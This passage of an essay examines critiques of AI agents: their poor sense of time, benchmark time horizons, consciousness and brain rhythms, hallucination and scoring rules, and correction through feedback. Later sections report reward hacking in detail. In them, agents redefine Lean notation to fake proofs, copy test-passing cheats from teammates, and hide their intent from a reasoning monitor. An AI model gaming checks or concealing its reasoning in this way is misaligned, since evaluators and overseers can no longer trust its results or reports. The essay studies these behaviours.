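Garikaparthi had models predict how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks. GPT-5's predictions were typically six times too long and GPT-4o's nearly four times. The models had learned from text how long people take, and they predicted similar durations for work they finished in seconds. Their estimates after the tasks were no better. GPT-4o estimated that it had spent 42 seconds on tasks that took 8, and in longer jobs with tools it reported 30 seconds for work that had taken 10 minutes.

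Those models are now old, and they had no clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested newer agents that could check the time. They gave each agent 222 tasks, from quiz questions to research projects, and asked it to work on each one for three different lengths of time. The longest was typically 16 times the shortest.

| Agent | Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which runs missed it | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times longer |
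|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, however long it was asked to take. When the researchers ran Fable in Astra's harness and Astra in Fable's, most of the gap remained, so the difference comes mainly from the models. All of the models run on digital computers, so Seth's limit on classical computation applies to them equally and can't explain why one keeps time so much better than another.

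Some of the failures fit his description. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a hard question, Fable reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock. It then wrote that it would pace itself against the requested time, and answered after 15 minutes. It received no new information about the time while it was reasoning. A person absorbed in a problem might also lose track of time, but would probably notice the difference between one minute and ten.

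Agents can estimate how long a job took after finishing it, but they rely on written evidence. When Sol had its normal session record, its estimates were typically within about 7% of the true time. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues, Sol's estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's by a factor of about 2.6.

An agent can also keep to a schedule without using the time well. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then waited. For all three agents, the longest requested time produced a better score than the shortest on only about a quarter of tasks.

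These were requests, and an agent that overran could still complete its task. In many real situations, information that arrives late is wrong. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, studied whether agents allow for the passage of time when deciding whether to use a tool. For instance, an assistant that looked up a train an hour ago should check again before its user leaves for the station. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko report that agents kept failing this kind of test even when they received timestamps. So besides having a clock, an agent has to treat the time as a reason to act.

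### What METR's hours measure

Agents can do long pieces of work despite their poor sense of time. The best-known measure of this comes from METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed that the length of tasks leading models could complete was doubling every four months. The update added tasks that would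 take people far longer, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

The hours in a time horizon measure difficulty by how long skilled people take to do the tasks, and the model may finish much sooner. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko set no time limit on their own tasks, the agents' median running times were between 6 and 13 minutes.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's method and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. A model with a measured horizon of 10 hours could then have a true horizon of anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

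Still, the steady growth in horizons is hard to reconcile with the idea that loops severely limit what AI can do. Programming jobs that take a skilled person longer are likely to involve more dead ends, and an agent has to get out of them to finish the job. These tasks give the agent ways to check its progress, but Seth's prediction is about open-ended situations, where it may be unclear what counts as progress.

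Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are closer to what Seth would expect, but there is a simpler explanation. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so models have had less useful practice at tasks that require judgement.

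### Godfrey-Smith on brain rhythms

The argument that brain rhythms matter is, by contrast, mainly about what a system feels. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, distinguishes two kinds of electrical activity in the brain. The first is the firing of neurons, which release chemicals that make other neurons more or less likely to fire. A computer can reproduce this network of influences fairly directly. The second consists of slower, more diffuse oscillations, in which charged particles move back and forth across the membranes of many cells at once. The rhythms and the firing affect each other, but Godfrey-Smith thinks they are partly distinct.

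In people, these rhythms differ between sleep and waking, under anaesthesia, and between relaxed and attentive states. Bees, flies and octopuses have similar rhythms that are also associated with sleep, anaesthesia and attention. This is surprising because their brains are very different from ours. A fly has about 200,000 neurons, and an octopus has around 500 million, only a third of them in its brain.

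The most detailed evidence comes from flies in Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory. Godfrey-Smith describes one experiment in a 2023 talk, *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*. Researchers moved a shape past a fly and recorded oscillations in its brain of 20 to 30 cycles per second (the beta range). Reward changed the beta response, and a sleep-like state greatly reduced it. A slower brain wave showed neither effect.

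In a later experiment, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. The flicker appeared in the flies' brain activity, so the researchers could tell which object a fly was attending to. Flies normally prefer the larger object. When the researchers activated a reward circuit in the flies' brains to make the smaller object more attractive, the flies attended to it more, and their beta oscillations synchronized with its flicker.

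Godfrey-Smith admits several doubts about whether brain rhythms matter to experience. Many neuroscientists think the rhythms are by-products, like the hum of an old computer. Oscillators synchronize easily, as even pendulum clocks do. The rhythms could also keep brain activity under control without contributing to thoughts or feelings. Jellyfish-like animals, which are probably not conscious, have simple versions of them. The philosopher Ned Block has asked him why flickering electric lights don't obviously affect experience if they can disturb rhythms that matter so much to it. Godfrey-Smith replies that this is a good question.

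He also says that the fly experiment would be more convincing if the researchers had manipulated the oscillations themselves. They manipulated reward instead, and both attention and the oscillations changed, so neither change necessarily caused the other. He does cite one study that manipulated a rhythm directly, in which an electrical device on the scalp brought a slow oscillation into closer synchrony and people did better at memory tasks. But better memory performance doesn't show that the rhythm affects what people feel.

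A more speculative argument compares experience with large-scale rhythms. While a person attends to one thing, mood, tiredness, background noise and the state of the body can all affect how things feel. Similarly, many influences can alter a large-scale rhythm at once. This resemblance makes rhythms a plausible explanation of experience, but it is weak evidence that they cause it.

Godfrey-Smith suspects that biology makes a big difference to felt experience and only a fine-grained difference to intelligence. If he is right, a generator's lack of brain rhythms is a reason to doubt that it feels anything, but little reason to distrust its answers.

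### Whether timing can be copied

In a standard argument for the possibility of conscious machines, we imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person goes on talking and behaving as before. It would be strange if her experience gradually faded while she noticed nothing, so perhaps consciousness doesn't depend on what the brain is made of.

Godfrey-Smith objects that no chip would do exactly the same job. Some signals would arrive a millisecond later, and some processes that used to happen together would no longer coincide. Two systems can be more or less alike in what they do, so he thinks it makes no sense to ask for a perfect copy in different material. Chalmers, who developed the replacement argument in detail, replies that neurons are noisy, so a chip is good enough if its output falls within the range the neuron might have produced. Godfrey-Smith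 answers that neurons also change as they work, and small differences add up over time.

This exchange shows that the replacement argument is weaker than it looks, because the argument depends on a copy that may be impossible to make. But the exchange doesn't show that the missing milliseconds matter to experience, because not every difference in timing has to affect it.

### Biological naturalism and mortal computation

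Seth defends a broader view, biological naturalism, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He defines it as the claim that only living systems can be conscious, though not all of them need be. He contrasts it with computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness.

Seth's argument for his own view begins with the body. The brain predicts the body's internal signals mainly to control them, for example to keep blood pressure within safe limits, and Seth thinks emotions and moods are how this regulation feels. Single cells also work to stay alive, by continually rebuilding themselves. One study suggests that neurons sometimes fire to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. If so, the same electrical pulse both carries a signal and helps maintain the cell, and nobody could separate the brain's "software" from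 the living material.

The idea of mortal computation, which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2022, supports a similar conclusion. Ordinary software is immortal in the sense that it can outlive any machine, because another computer can run it and get the same result. This requires constant error correction to keep each 1 a 1 and each 0 a 0, which uses a lot of energy. A mortal computation exploits the quirks of one piece of hardware. It can be much more efficient, but it is lost when the hardware fails.

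Seth mentions an early example by Adrian Thompson, who used simulated evolution to configure computer chips for various tasks. Some designs depended on where their components were relative to the power supply. Others worked only at certain room temperatures, so Thompson tried evolving designs in fridges set to different temperatures. Copying such a design to another chip could also stop it working.

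Seth argues that brains are too energy-efficient to be performing immortal computations. If they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal, meaning inseparable from the tissue. If consciousness depends on those computations, the software of current AI systems can't be conscious. Even if all this is true, efficiency may be a separate matter from consciousness, since natural selection would favor saving energy either way.

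Seth also distinguishes consciousness from intelligence. A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, and he thinks a simulation of a conscious brain may not feel anything. But intelligence is mostly about doing things, so an accurate enough simulation of it may count as real intelligence. He leaves open whether some biological forms of intelligence are too hard to simulate. In the Big Think essay he goes further and doubts that even mortal computation would completely free machines from loops, but he offers no separate argument for this.

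### Whether only living things have the right properties

Some critics reply that brain rhythms are a form of computation. Ruffini, in *Consciousness Is Not Computation*, proposes that one physical system computes another if simplified descriptions of the two behave in the same way:

C(A) ≅ C(B)

A and B are the systems, C stands for simplifying, and ≅ means the results have the same structure. Under this definition, a computer that simulates the ocean computes the ocean, and the ocean also computes the computer. In Ruffini's model of the brain, slow rhythms carry predictions and fast rhythms carry information from the senses. Their interaction produces the prediction error, which is the difference between the predictions and the sensory information.

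This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that oscillating and computing are opposites. But under this definition everything that changes over time computes something, so the definition can't settle which systems are conscious. Ruffini agrees that the real question is what kind of computation matters. The definition also doesn't answer Seth's storm example, because a computer can share the simplified structure of a storm without making anything wet.

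Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, raises the more damaging objection that most of the properties Seth discusses may be unique to living things only for now. Some new chips already work in continuous time and depend on fine-grained timing, and Hinton proposed mortal computation with industrial uses in mind. If biological naturalists say precisely which property matters, engineers may build a machine that has it. They could avoid this by always choosing a property that machines still lack, but then their theory would only track the current gaps in technology.

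Seth and Godfrey-Smith can accept much of this. Seth allows that a living system need not be made of carbon compounds. Godfrey-Smith thinks an artificial system might qualify if its hardware had something like cell membranes and real large-scale rhythms, even if it wasn't fully alive. Their remaining claim is about present-day computers, which is all claim 3 requires.

Anyone who ties consciousness to a property of living things still has to explain why that property matters. A blog post, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, quotes several published replies that raise this problem. Leonard Dung reduces Seth's argument to two premises: only living systems have a certain feature, and consciousness requires that feature. Matthias Michel disputes the second premise, pointing out that sponges, bacteria and yeast also minimize free energy, and that people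 keep digesting food and fighting infections while unconscious. Eric Schwitzgebel disputes the first, arguing that a robot could maintain and rebuild itself.

Brain rhythms withstand Michel's objection better than metabolism does. Metabolism continues under anaesthesia, whereas brain rhythms change when a person loses consciousness. The rhythms could therefore distinguish conscious states from unconscious ones, although jellyfish-like animals have them too, which suggests that having just any rhythm is not enough for consciousness.

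### What this implies for moral status

Claim 3 is weak as an argument about competence. Agents are bad at noticing time unless they are told what it is, and users have good reason to limit an agent that works unattended or has to meet a deadline. But the large differences between models suggest that much of this weakness comes from training. Competence also has little to do with moral status, meaning whether a system's interests count for their own sake. We can't settle that question by checking whether an agent repeats failed commands or completes long, difficult tasks.

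However, the same blog post argues that an AI system might have moral status without being conscious, for instance if frustrating its preferences were wrong in itself. On that view, having stable preferences and acting on them might count toward moral status, and both are closer to competence than to feeling.

Claim 3 is stronger as an argument about consciousness, though far from conclusive. Many philosophers think that a being matters morally if and only if it can feel. If they are right and brain rhythms are necessary for feeling, people should be more cautious about how they treat flies than how they treat today's computers, whatever programs those computers run. Godfrey-Smith draws roughly this conclusion, but he also expects consciousness to come in degrees, with no sharp line between animals that have it and animals that don't. If so, it is unclear how much moral weight a fly or an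 earthworm should get.

Seth worries that fluent AI systems will still seem conscious to people who accept arguments that they are not. He compares this to a visual illusion that persists after someone has measured the lines. People may then care about machines that feel nothing, or get used to ignoring what looks like suffering.

New hardware could make competence an even worse guide to moral status. Godfrey-Smith thinks that organoids, small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue, may soon raise practical ethical problems. An organoid can't write a sentence or repair a program, but on his view it could have a stronger claim to moral concern than the most capable text generator because it is made of living neurons.

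## How mistakes are corrected by the world

Claim 4 of the critique is that nothing corrects generators and that they have nothing at stake. Either can be true without the other. A crossword solver can check her answers the next day, but she loses nothing if they are wrong. Someone who puts her savings into a pension fund has a great deal at stake and may wait thirty years to learn whether she chose well. Engineers can build correction into a system more easily than stakes, and they have been adding more correction.

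### Testing beliefs by acting on them

Pragmatist philosophers made action the test of belief. Charles Sanders Peirce argued in the 1870s that to believe something is to be ready to act on it, and that the meaning of a claim lies in the practical effects that would follow if it were true. Calling a stone hard, for example, means that most things will not scratch it, which anyone can test. William James added in *Pragmatism* (1907) that people test very few of their beliefs themselves. He wrote that most beliefs circulate on credit, like banknotes that pass as long as nobody refuses them, and that this works only because somebody has checked the facts directly.

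If James is right, people, too, depend on other people's checks. Text generators are unusual because they make no checks of their own during pre-training. Clark described this gap when he wrote that generators have "no way to test, evaluate, and improve" their model of the world, although he noted that some algorithms already launch advertisements and adjust to how buyers respond.

A critic could easily use the missing test to explain why chatbots state falsehoods so confidently, though Clark does not. A walker who is sure that the ice on a pond will hold her finds out when she steps on it, and a few such surprises teach her which of her beliefs to trust. A generator gets no such surprises, so it gives a false date in the same assured tone as a true one. If this explanation is right, all systems without bodies should have the fault to a similar degree.

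### How scoring can reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain the same fault without mentioning bodies. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues trace some errors to pre-training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a network cannot work one out from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect a network fresh from pre-training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every date in the text is correct. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once to estimate how much a sample had missed.

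So far this supports the critics, since a system that only learns to predict text will produce falsehoods. But a person who had never heard Kalai's birthday wouldn't know it either, however much she had acted in the world, though unlike the system she would probably admit that she didn't know.

A network may also have information about how likely its answers are to be right. After pre-training, which is passive, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so answers to which it gave a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. Its calibration was worse after reinforcement learning, which uses feedback. The ice example would suggest the opposite. However, the result covers only the probabilities the network gave to options A to D, and a chatbot can have accurate probabilities and still write a bad sentence.

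Kalai and colleagues blame the marking. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If p is the probability that the model's best answer is right, the expected scores are:

answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstaining: 0

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365. Training a model to do well on such tests therefore trains it to bluff, much as some students do in exams. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

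They propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when the model's confidence p is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model is 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it does better to abstain. At 90%, the expected score rises to 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, and the model should answer.

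Both explanations attribute the problem to feedback. Kalai and colleagues note that people learn to admit doubt mainly outside school, from what happens to them when they are wrong, and Clark could agree. But if Kalai and colleagues are right, a different way of marking would fix much of the problem without giving the system a body or letting it act in the world. They also point out that a program with a list of stored answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood. Such a program would be of little use, but it shows that a system without a body need not bluff.

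### Guessing rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures the share of the factual questions a model fails to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In late October, the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put this guessing rate at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates for two newer models, 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

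None of these models has a body, so the lack of one can't explain why one model guesses almost fifteen times as often as another. General ability doesn't explain it either. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 got 57% of the facts right, more than any other model, but guessed on 86% of the rest. The rate can also change quickly. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it fell from 92% to 51% when OpenAI moved to GPT-6 Astra in September, but two months later GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often again. Artificial Analysis revised its questions in October, so the earlier figures are only roughly comparable with the later ones.

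A low guessing rate has a drawback. The table gives approximate results for three models, with the total score each would get if the penalty for a mistake were 1 point or 9 points. A 9-point penalty corresponds to a threshold of 90%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if a mistake costs 1 | Score if a mistake costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | −91 |
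| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | 29 |

The scores with a penalty of 1 are the company's own, and the split for Claude Opus 5.5 follows from its score and guessing rate. Opus comes first and Argon last when mistakes carry no penalty, but a penalty of 9 points reverses the order. The models weren't told about that penalty, and might have declined to answer more often if they had been. Still, the table shows why a developer whose customers compare models by the number of right answers has little reason to train its models to guess less. Even Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes the guessing rates, gives right answers twice as much weight as avoiding wrong ones in its main index.

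Restraint may come naturally to creatures that suffer for their mistakes, whereas developers have to train it into a generator. If so, the lack of a body only explains why developers have to do this work, and Argon's 4% suggests that they can do it.

Guessing isn't always a fault. Artificial Analysis (2025) makes an exception for tasks such as writing new software, where an attempt that might not work is still useful. A programmer or an AI agent can run the code and soon learn whether it works.

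### Correction from code, proofs and reward

An agent that runs its code gets a kind of correction that pre-training doesn't offer. An error message depends on what the program did, not on what people have written about similar programs, so the agent can learn that a method widely recommended online no longer works.

Proof checkers do something similar for mathematics. The user of a checker such as Lean writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the checker tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user writes the numbers as 2m and 2n and their sum as 2(m + n). If the user wrote 2(m × n) by mistake, the checker would reject that step and point to it. A wrong attempt takes only a little computing time, so an agent can make thousands of them.

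Both kinds of correction can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, so what it learns lasts after the task ends. Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make the general case for this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

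Silver and Sutton mainly argue for rewards that measure consequences, such as a user's resting heart rate after a month of fitness advice, or her exam results after a course of lessons. Often a person instead rates a model's answer without seeing what happens when somebody follows it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and say it limits the system to ideas that the rater already appreciates. They also imagine a language model trained on the thought of earlier centuries, which might have explained physics by spirits, or later by Newton's laws. People got past each of those stages by running experiments. This is close to Clark's view, though Silver and Sutton expect machines to do the experimenting.

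The argument is strongest against training that relies entirely on imitation and human ratings. It is a weaker argument for giving AI systems bodies, because AlphaProof's experience consisted of exchanges with another program. AlphaProof needed a way to check its work that didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

### Research without an automatic check

If agents' success depends on easy and reliable correction, they should do best in fields that provide it. Mathematics fits this well, since AI systems have produced machine-checked proofs for problems that had been open for decades. AI research is a more mixed case, because an agent can run experiments but may have to interpret the results itself.

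OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) described coding agents as speeding up AI research, though their performance remained uneven. In a September post of the same name, OpenAI said its system could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results were worth pursuing, and this part of research has no automatic check.

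People who judge an agent's results often rely on its own report, which may not match the experiments. Suppose an agent has to invent a training method that improves on the usual one by 20%, and its best attempt yields only 2%. The agent has had plenty of correction, because every experiment returned a number.

The agent may still describe the 2% as a breakthrough if its developers have rewarded reports that sound successful. Kalai and colleagues' argument about exams would also apply, because a confident claim would score higher than an admission of failure.

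### Passing the check instead of doing the task

Any check is a substitute for an aim, and a system trained on the check may learn to pass it without achieving the aim. Researchers call this reward hacking. Suppose a programmer wants a function that doubles a number and tests it with 2, 5 and 7. A program that only stores the answers 4, 10 and 14 will pass, although it can't double 8. Clark's advertising algorithms have the same weakness, because buyers' responses correct an algorithm's predictions about what sells but don't correct false claims in the advertisement.

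In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents that could see a running measure of their own payoff, such as a balance or a score. The agents learned to chase the displayed number at the expense of the real task, and they did the same in kinds of task they had not been trained on.

A proof checker can accept a false result if the program around it leaves a loophole. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical problems in Lean. The grading program blocked four Lean commands that agents might misuse, but it did not stop them from introducing new notation. One agent found that it could change the meaning of the symbols in a theorem, so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true while its wording stayed the same. The platform added every accepted proof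 to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones while looking for good technique. Soon the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Lean had correctly checked that the steps followed, but they did not prove the original conjectures. Mathematicians still have to read a theorem's statement and definitions to catch this kind of error.

### How cheating spreads among AI agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of contagion in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing special code for particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. Agents could honestly submit a correct program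 that failed or report the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

Agents in a team could open a shared record of code their teammates had submitted. In most experiments, each submission carried the label "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. The table gives results from several of the experiments, all with the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

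| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The second row matters most for claim 4. Vaid traced the difference between 7% and 33% to the one sentence about acceptance. Of the 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't given it. No agent had yet seen another cheat. Learning from the sentence how the check worked was enough to make many of them try to pass the check instead of doing the task.

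A cheat also shows other agents a method. This may be why so many agents copied a cheat marked as rejected in the record, and why agents were more likely to cheat after seeing six honest teammates fail. Approval adds a kind of permission. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the earlier acceptance as a reason for copying. Such reasoning can leave out the real cause, so the experiments in which Vaid changed only the label are better evidence.

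In the largest experiment, Vaid put 256 agents in a network where each could see the previous code of six neighbours, and repeated this 12 times. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the code had no labels. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

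Warnings from honest agents helped, but their timing mattered. When a teammate posted in the team chat that the test was faulty and that the rules forbade the cheat, 20% of agents still cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if the record had already accepted the cheat. With unlabelled records, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 when there was one warning and 2 when there were two.

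The habit of cheating carried over only partly to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

These results are limited because four-fifths of the agents used one model, the tasks were all programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It has no body either, so lacking a body doesn't by itself lead to this kind of cheating. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did,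 so how models rank may depend on the setting.

Vaid recommends that systems label work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. Hidden tests are harder to game, though a determined agent can look for flaws in them too. Punishing the cheating that a monitor catches can lead agents to hide their intent. In an experiment Vaid cites, researchers added a monitor of the model's reasoning to the training reward. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing down that they meant to.

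### Where correction is cheap, slow or dangerous

Correction is easiest where a program can test an attempt in seconds and a failed attempt harms nobody. This is true of much of programming and formal mathematics, games, and some kinds of engineering that have good simulators. In these areas, the first half of claim 4 is out of date, and the main worry is whether the test matches the aim.

In other areas the world does provide feedback, but slowly. Suppose a medical AI's advice on aftercare would cut the rate of a surgical complication from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement by the usual statistical standard, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group, and it would have to wait to see which of them developed the complication. Silver and Sutton cite drug trials as an example of this delay, which they count as a safety benefit because it slows any system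 that improves itself through experience.

In some settings an agent can't be allowed to learn from its mistakes, because a single one would do too much damage. For example, a system can't safely find out by trial and error how much pressure a chemical plant can take. It can practise on a simulator, but then its corrections reflect what the people who wrote the simulator believed about the plant, including anything they got wrong.

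Living agents have no advantage in many of these cases. People who work with pressure vessels don't learn how strong they are by bursting them, and a doctor in an emergency department may never learn what happened to most of her patients. In such cases, people depend on the credit that James described, and on institutions that keep records and check them. Acting in the world corrects a mistaken judgement only if whoever made it learns the result.

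Almost nothing still corrects a chatbot's mistakes in ordinary conversations. A user who asks whether a mole on his arm looks harmless may see a doctor the next week, and the doctor's answer goes into his medical file. Unless he returns to the chat and reports it, the developer can learn only from his opinion of the reply, which he probably gave before he saw the doctor.

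## Having something to lose

If a chatbot tells a man that a dangerous mole is harmless, he may die, but nothing happens to the chatbot. Some critics think a system with nothing to lose has no basis for treating one fact as more important than another, so it cannot judge well however much people correct it.

### How living things keep themselves going

The idea comes from the philosophy of biology. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Hans Jonas compared organisms with lifeless things such as stones. A stone lasts because its matter stays put, whereas an organism lasts by replacing its matter and dies if the exchange stops. Jonas called this "needful freedom" because an organism does not depend on particular atoms but always needs new ones. The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger uses the phrase in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) to contrast organisms with computer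 programs. People can store a program, erase it and reload it as often as they like, and it will run as well as before.

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made the idea more precise and called it autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell's chemistry makes proteins and fats, some of which form a membrane. The membrane maintains the conditions in which the proteins work, and the proteins keep the chemistry going. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars but does not make itself. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) calls such a network of processes precarious because each process would break down without the others.

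Self-production alone determines only whether a cell is alive. To explain how things can go better or worse for the cell, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo added adaptivity, the ability to detect a drift towards the limits of survival and reverse it. A bacterium does this when it swims towards sugar and away from a toxin. It has no thoughts about either, but the sugar is good for it and the toxin is bad for it whether or not anyone observes it.

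### From staying alive to things that matter

Jaeger and others build a larger argument on this basis. It has five premises (1 to 5) and two conclusions.

1. An organism has to keep working in order to go on existing.
2. Some events therefore help it to continue, and others threaten it.
3. This makes those events good or bad for the organism, by a standard that comes from its own make-up.
4. Things can matter to a system only by a standard of this kind.
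5. A program does not have to work in order to go on existing.
6. So nothing matters to a program.
7. So a program cannot work out what is relevant, and without that it cannot judge.

The first two premises are ordinary biology. Premise 3 is more doubtful, because a candle flame also needs a steady supply of fuel and air, and nobody thinks a draught is bad for the flame. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues answer in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) that a flame just burns through its fuel, while a cell uses energy to rebuild the parts that capture more energy. That difference is real, but we still need to explain why it would make a chemical event good or bad.

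Premise 4 is the hardest to defend. Jaeger and colleagues write that "true internal motivation can only arise from precariousness", but people ruin their health for their art and leave money to causes that will outlive them. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to offspring, relatives or other members of the species. This may explain how a mother came to care about her child, but her concern is still for the child's survival and not her own. Kiverstein and colleagues agree that human concerns go far beyond staying alive. They also think a robot might acquire norms from self-sustaining habits of movement, without a metabolism. Precariousness could then explain how things first came to matter, even if things can also come to matter without it.

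Premise 5 fits current systems well. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) conclude that a language model is not the product of its own activity, is not directly affected by it, and does not generate its own goals. A model's performance influences how long it stays in use, since developers retire models that perform badly, but the developers do everything needed to keep it in existence.

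### Machines that don't give a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland made a related complaint in 1979 that does not rely on survival. He said the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University lecture notes, he reasoned that some stories make sense only to a reader who knows what it is like to feel guilty, ashamed or embarrassed, and that those feelings require a self that events can diminish or enlarge. A translator who missed the embarrassment in such a story would translate it badly. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies the argument to large language models and treats care and the capacity to take responsibility as conditions of understanding anything.

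This has not held up as a prediction about translation. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents, but they report that the models explain jokes and translate with attention to context. Haugeland could still say that a model doesn't share the embarrassment it describes, but then a good translation is not evidence of sharing it.

Brian Cantwell Smith developed Haugeland's point in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is calculation, including what neural networks do. Philosophy Now's review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, gives the example of a network that learns to recognize cats from millions of photographs. The network still only reckons, because the outcome means nothing to it. The review says such systems have no "skin in the game".

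That phrase could mislead, because Smith is asking for commitment to the truth and to other people, which is different from having something of one's own to lose. The University of Toronto, where he was a professor, reports that he describes judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. A dispassionate judge cares about reaching the right verdict but doesn't gain from either one. Commitment to the truth can even conflict with self-interest, as when a scientist's results undermine a theory her reputation depends on.

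### The frame problem

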